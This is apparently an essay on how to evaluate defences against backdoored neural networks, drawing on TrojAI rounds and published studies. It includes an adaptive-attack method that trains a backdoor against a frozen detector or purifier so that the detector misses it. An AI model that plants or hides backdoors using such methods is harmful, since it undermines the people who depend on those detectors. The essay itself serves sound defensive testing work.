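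Filtering out weak backdoors can hide a detector's failures, as TrojAI's language-model rounds show. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues report that their scanner reached an AUROC of 1.00 in one round, as did at least one other entry. In the April 2024 round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. TrojAI's evaluators ran the best entries from four teams with perfect scores on 12 models chosen for weaker triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier question-answering round weaker triggers lowered the median AUROC by less than 0.05. But a tester who includes only strong backdoors can't tell which of these cases applies.

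For input-level detectors, the tester should report detection rates separately for triggered inputs on which the attack works and those on which it fails, because missing a trigger that has no effect does no harm.

### Include models without a backdoor

Most models that a defence protects will probably have no backdoor, and on those it can only reduce accuracy, reject good inputs or cause delay. Abad and colleagues recommend reporting clean accuracy on such models. Their results for SCALE-UP on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K models show how large the damage can be.

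The clean models should vary in architecture, dataset, training settings and accuracy. TrojAI's evaluators found that many scanners worked well on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the model's accuracy. Abad and colleagues, however, found strong sensitivity to architecture and dataset.

Some of the clean models used in the test should also contain accidental shortcuts. TrojAI's researchers found that ordinary models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that these often caused false alarms. An input-level detector might similarly flag every image of a cow in a field.

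### Give the attacker the code

The next test uses an attacker who has the frozen defence and trains against it. For a detector, the attacker can add the suspicion score to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = clean loss + backdoor loss + λ × average score of triggered inputs

When λ is 0, the attack is an ordinary one. The tester raises λ in steps and records clean accuracy, attack success and detection at each one. The defence has helped if the attacker can evade it only by making the backdoor fail or the model visibly inaccurate. Against a purifier, the attacker can train on purified copies of the triggered images, so that the model learns whatever part of the trigger survives purification. Against a defence with a memory, such as TRIM, the attacker should also be able to send misleading inputs beforehand.

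Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes its adaptive attack as best-effort and acknowledges that someone may find a better one because the possibilities are open-ended. A result is easier to judge if it is reported with the number of attack strategies tried and the computing time spent, and if someone other than the defence's designer carried out the attack.

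### Count errors at a realistic rate of attack

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 contain a trigger. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only about one flagged input in 556 contains a trigger.

The test sets in research papers contain a much higher proportion of triggered inputs. *DetectViT* (2026), which presents an inference-time detector for vision transformers, triggers 5% of its test inputs by default, 500 times the rate in this example. The table shows how the same detector would perform on a million inputs at different trigger rates.

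| Share of inputs with a trigger | Triggered inputs caught | Clean inputs flagged | Share of flagged inputs with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 48.6% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it averages over all thresholds and doesn't depend on how common triggers are. If clean and triggered scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.98. To cut its false alarms from 49,995 to about 100, the defender has to raise the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.01%, and the detector then catches only about 21 of the 100 triggered inputs. A detector that ranked 96% of triggered inputs above every clean one and the other 4% at random would have the same AUROC, but it would catch 96 of the 100 at that false positive rate.

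The tester should therefore report detection at a false positive rate that the service could tolerate. Measuring a low rate takes a lot of clean data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the tester would have to run the detector on about 30,000 clean inputs without it flagging any, and the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

No single figure is enough to describe a defence. One that rejects every input has an attack success rate of zero, and one that does nothing has perfect clean accuracy relative to the original model. The following measures need to appear together:

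- attack success rate, as a share of all triggered inputs, including those the defence rejects
- clean accuracy, as a share of all clean inputs, with a rejection counted as a failure to answer correctly
- the share of clean inputs rejected
- running time, compared with the undefended model on the same hardware

If a model is 90% accurate and its detector rejects 5% of clean inputs regardless of whether the model is right, users get correct answers for 85.5% of clean inputs. Accuracy on the accepted inputs is still 90%, so reporting only that figure would hide the effect of the rejections on users.

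Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the papers they reviewed report running time. They recommend measuring it on both backdoored and clean models, because some defences in their experiments ran faster on clean models and others ran slower.

TrojAI's mitigation rounds in 2024 allowed teams to reject or purify inputs at the time of use, and combined attack success and accuracy into a score called fidelity:

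fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Fidelity is 0 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for a perfect one. I-BAU's figures on ImageNet-1K, where the model's accuracy collapsed, would give about 0.03. But a defence that halves the attack success rate without reducing accuracy scores 0.5, and so does one that eliminates the attack but halves accuracy. A hospital and a spam filter's operator would choose differently between these two, so fidelity can't replace separate figures for attack success and accuracy.

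### How existing recommendations and studies compare

Abad and colleagues recommend much of this protocol, including varied datasets and architectures, attacks of different difficulty, adaptive attackers, clean models and repeated runs. They also want every paper to publish its code, which an outside attacker would need. About 80% of papers already do so.

They also recommend tuning and validating a defence on several datasets, but they don't ask designers to withhold whole trigger families. Using several datasets should produce a sturdier defence, but the tester can't then use the tuning datasets to measure how well it transfers, and has to hold out at least one more.

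Some recent inference-time studies, including STEP, Lite-BD and TED-LaST, meet several of the conditions, though STEP and TED-LaST were not tested against attacks aimed at their own designs. *DetectViT* covers four attacks on several vision transformers and tasks, and reports detection and false positive rates as well as AUROC.

TrojAI tested an inference-time defence under unusually strict conditions. SRI International, a participating team, built PSMA, a network that takes a model's activations on a new input and on a set of reference images. It learns either to reject triggered inputs or to correct the activations. SRI trained it on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of which had patch triggers, and submitted it to the June 2024 mitigation round, where the organisers kept the test models hidden. Rejection achieved a fidelity of 0.79. Correction achieved 0.94 according to the final report's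 text but 0.97 according to its table.

This is good evidence that an inference-time defence can work on models its designers haven't seen. It is weaker evidence about new trigger families, because the training models contained only patch triggers and the reported scores don't separate results by family. In a further experiment on an earlier dataset, the attack success rate after correction rose from about 18% to 29% when the reference images came from outside the task, which suggests a limit.

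### Cost, and a smaller design

Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. These runs used about 78% of the study's computing credits, which were a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Preparation, errors and repetitions used the rest.

A full version of the protocol would cover 162 combinations of six trigger families, three datasets, three architectures and three poisoning rates. With three runs of each, plus three clean models for every pairing of dataset and architecture, that makes 513 models. At an hour and a half per model, a single defence would take about 32 days to test, before any adaptive attacks.

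A Latin square cuts this down. For each trigger family, the tester trains nine models instead of 27:

| Architecture | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |

Every architecture appears with every dataset, and every poisoning rate appears once with each architecture and each dataset. Clean-label attacks would need rates based on the target class instead. Six families require 54 models. Nine clean models and two extra runs of one setting per family bring the total to 75, which would take just under five days at the same average time per model.

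The smaller design can miss a failure that occurs only in a combination it omits. It also can't always identify the cause of a failure. If a defence fails only for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, the architecture, the dataset or the poisoning rate could be responsible. The tester can then change one factor at a time, which requires a few more models. Adaptive attacks can wait until a defence passes the first stage.

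Sharing the trained models would reduce the work further. An inference-time defence leaves the model unchanged, so researchers can test many defences on the same 75 models. Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results so that each team doesn't have to rerun every rival defence. But designers who can see the models and their triggers can tune their defences to them, so a shared collection needs a hidden part, as TrojAI had, and new trigger families from time to time.
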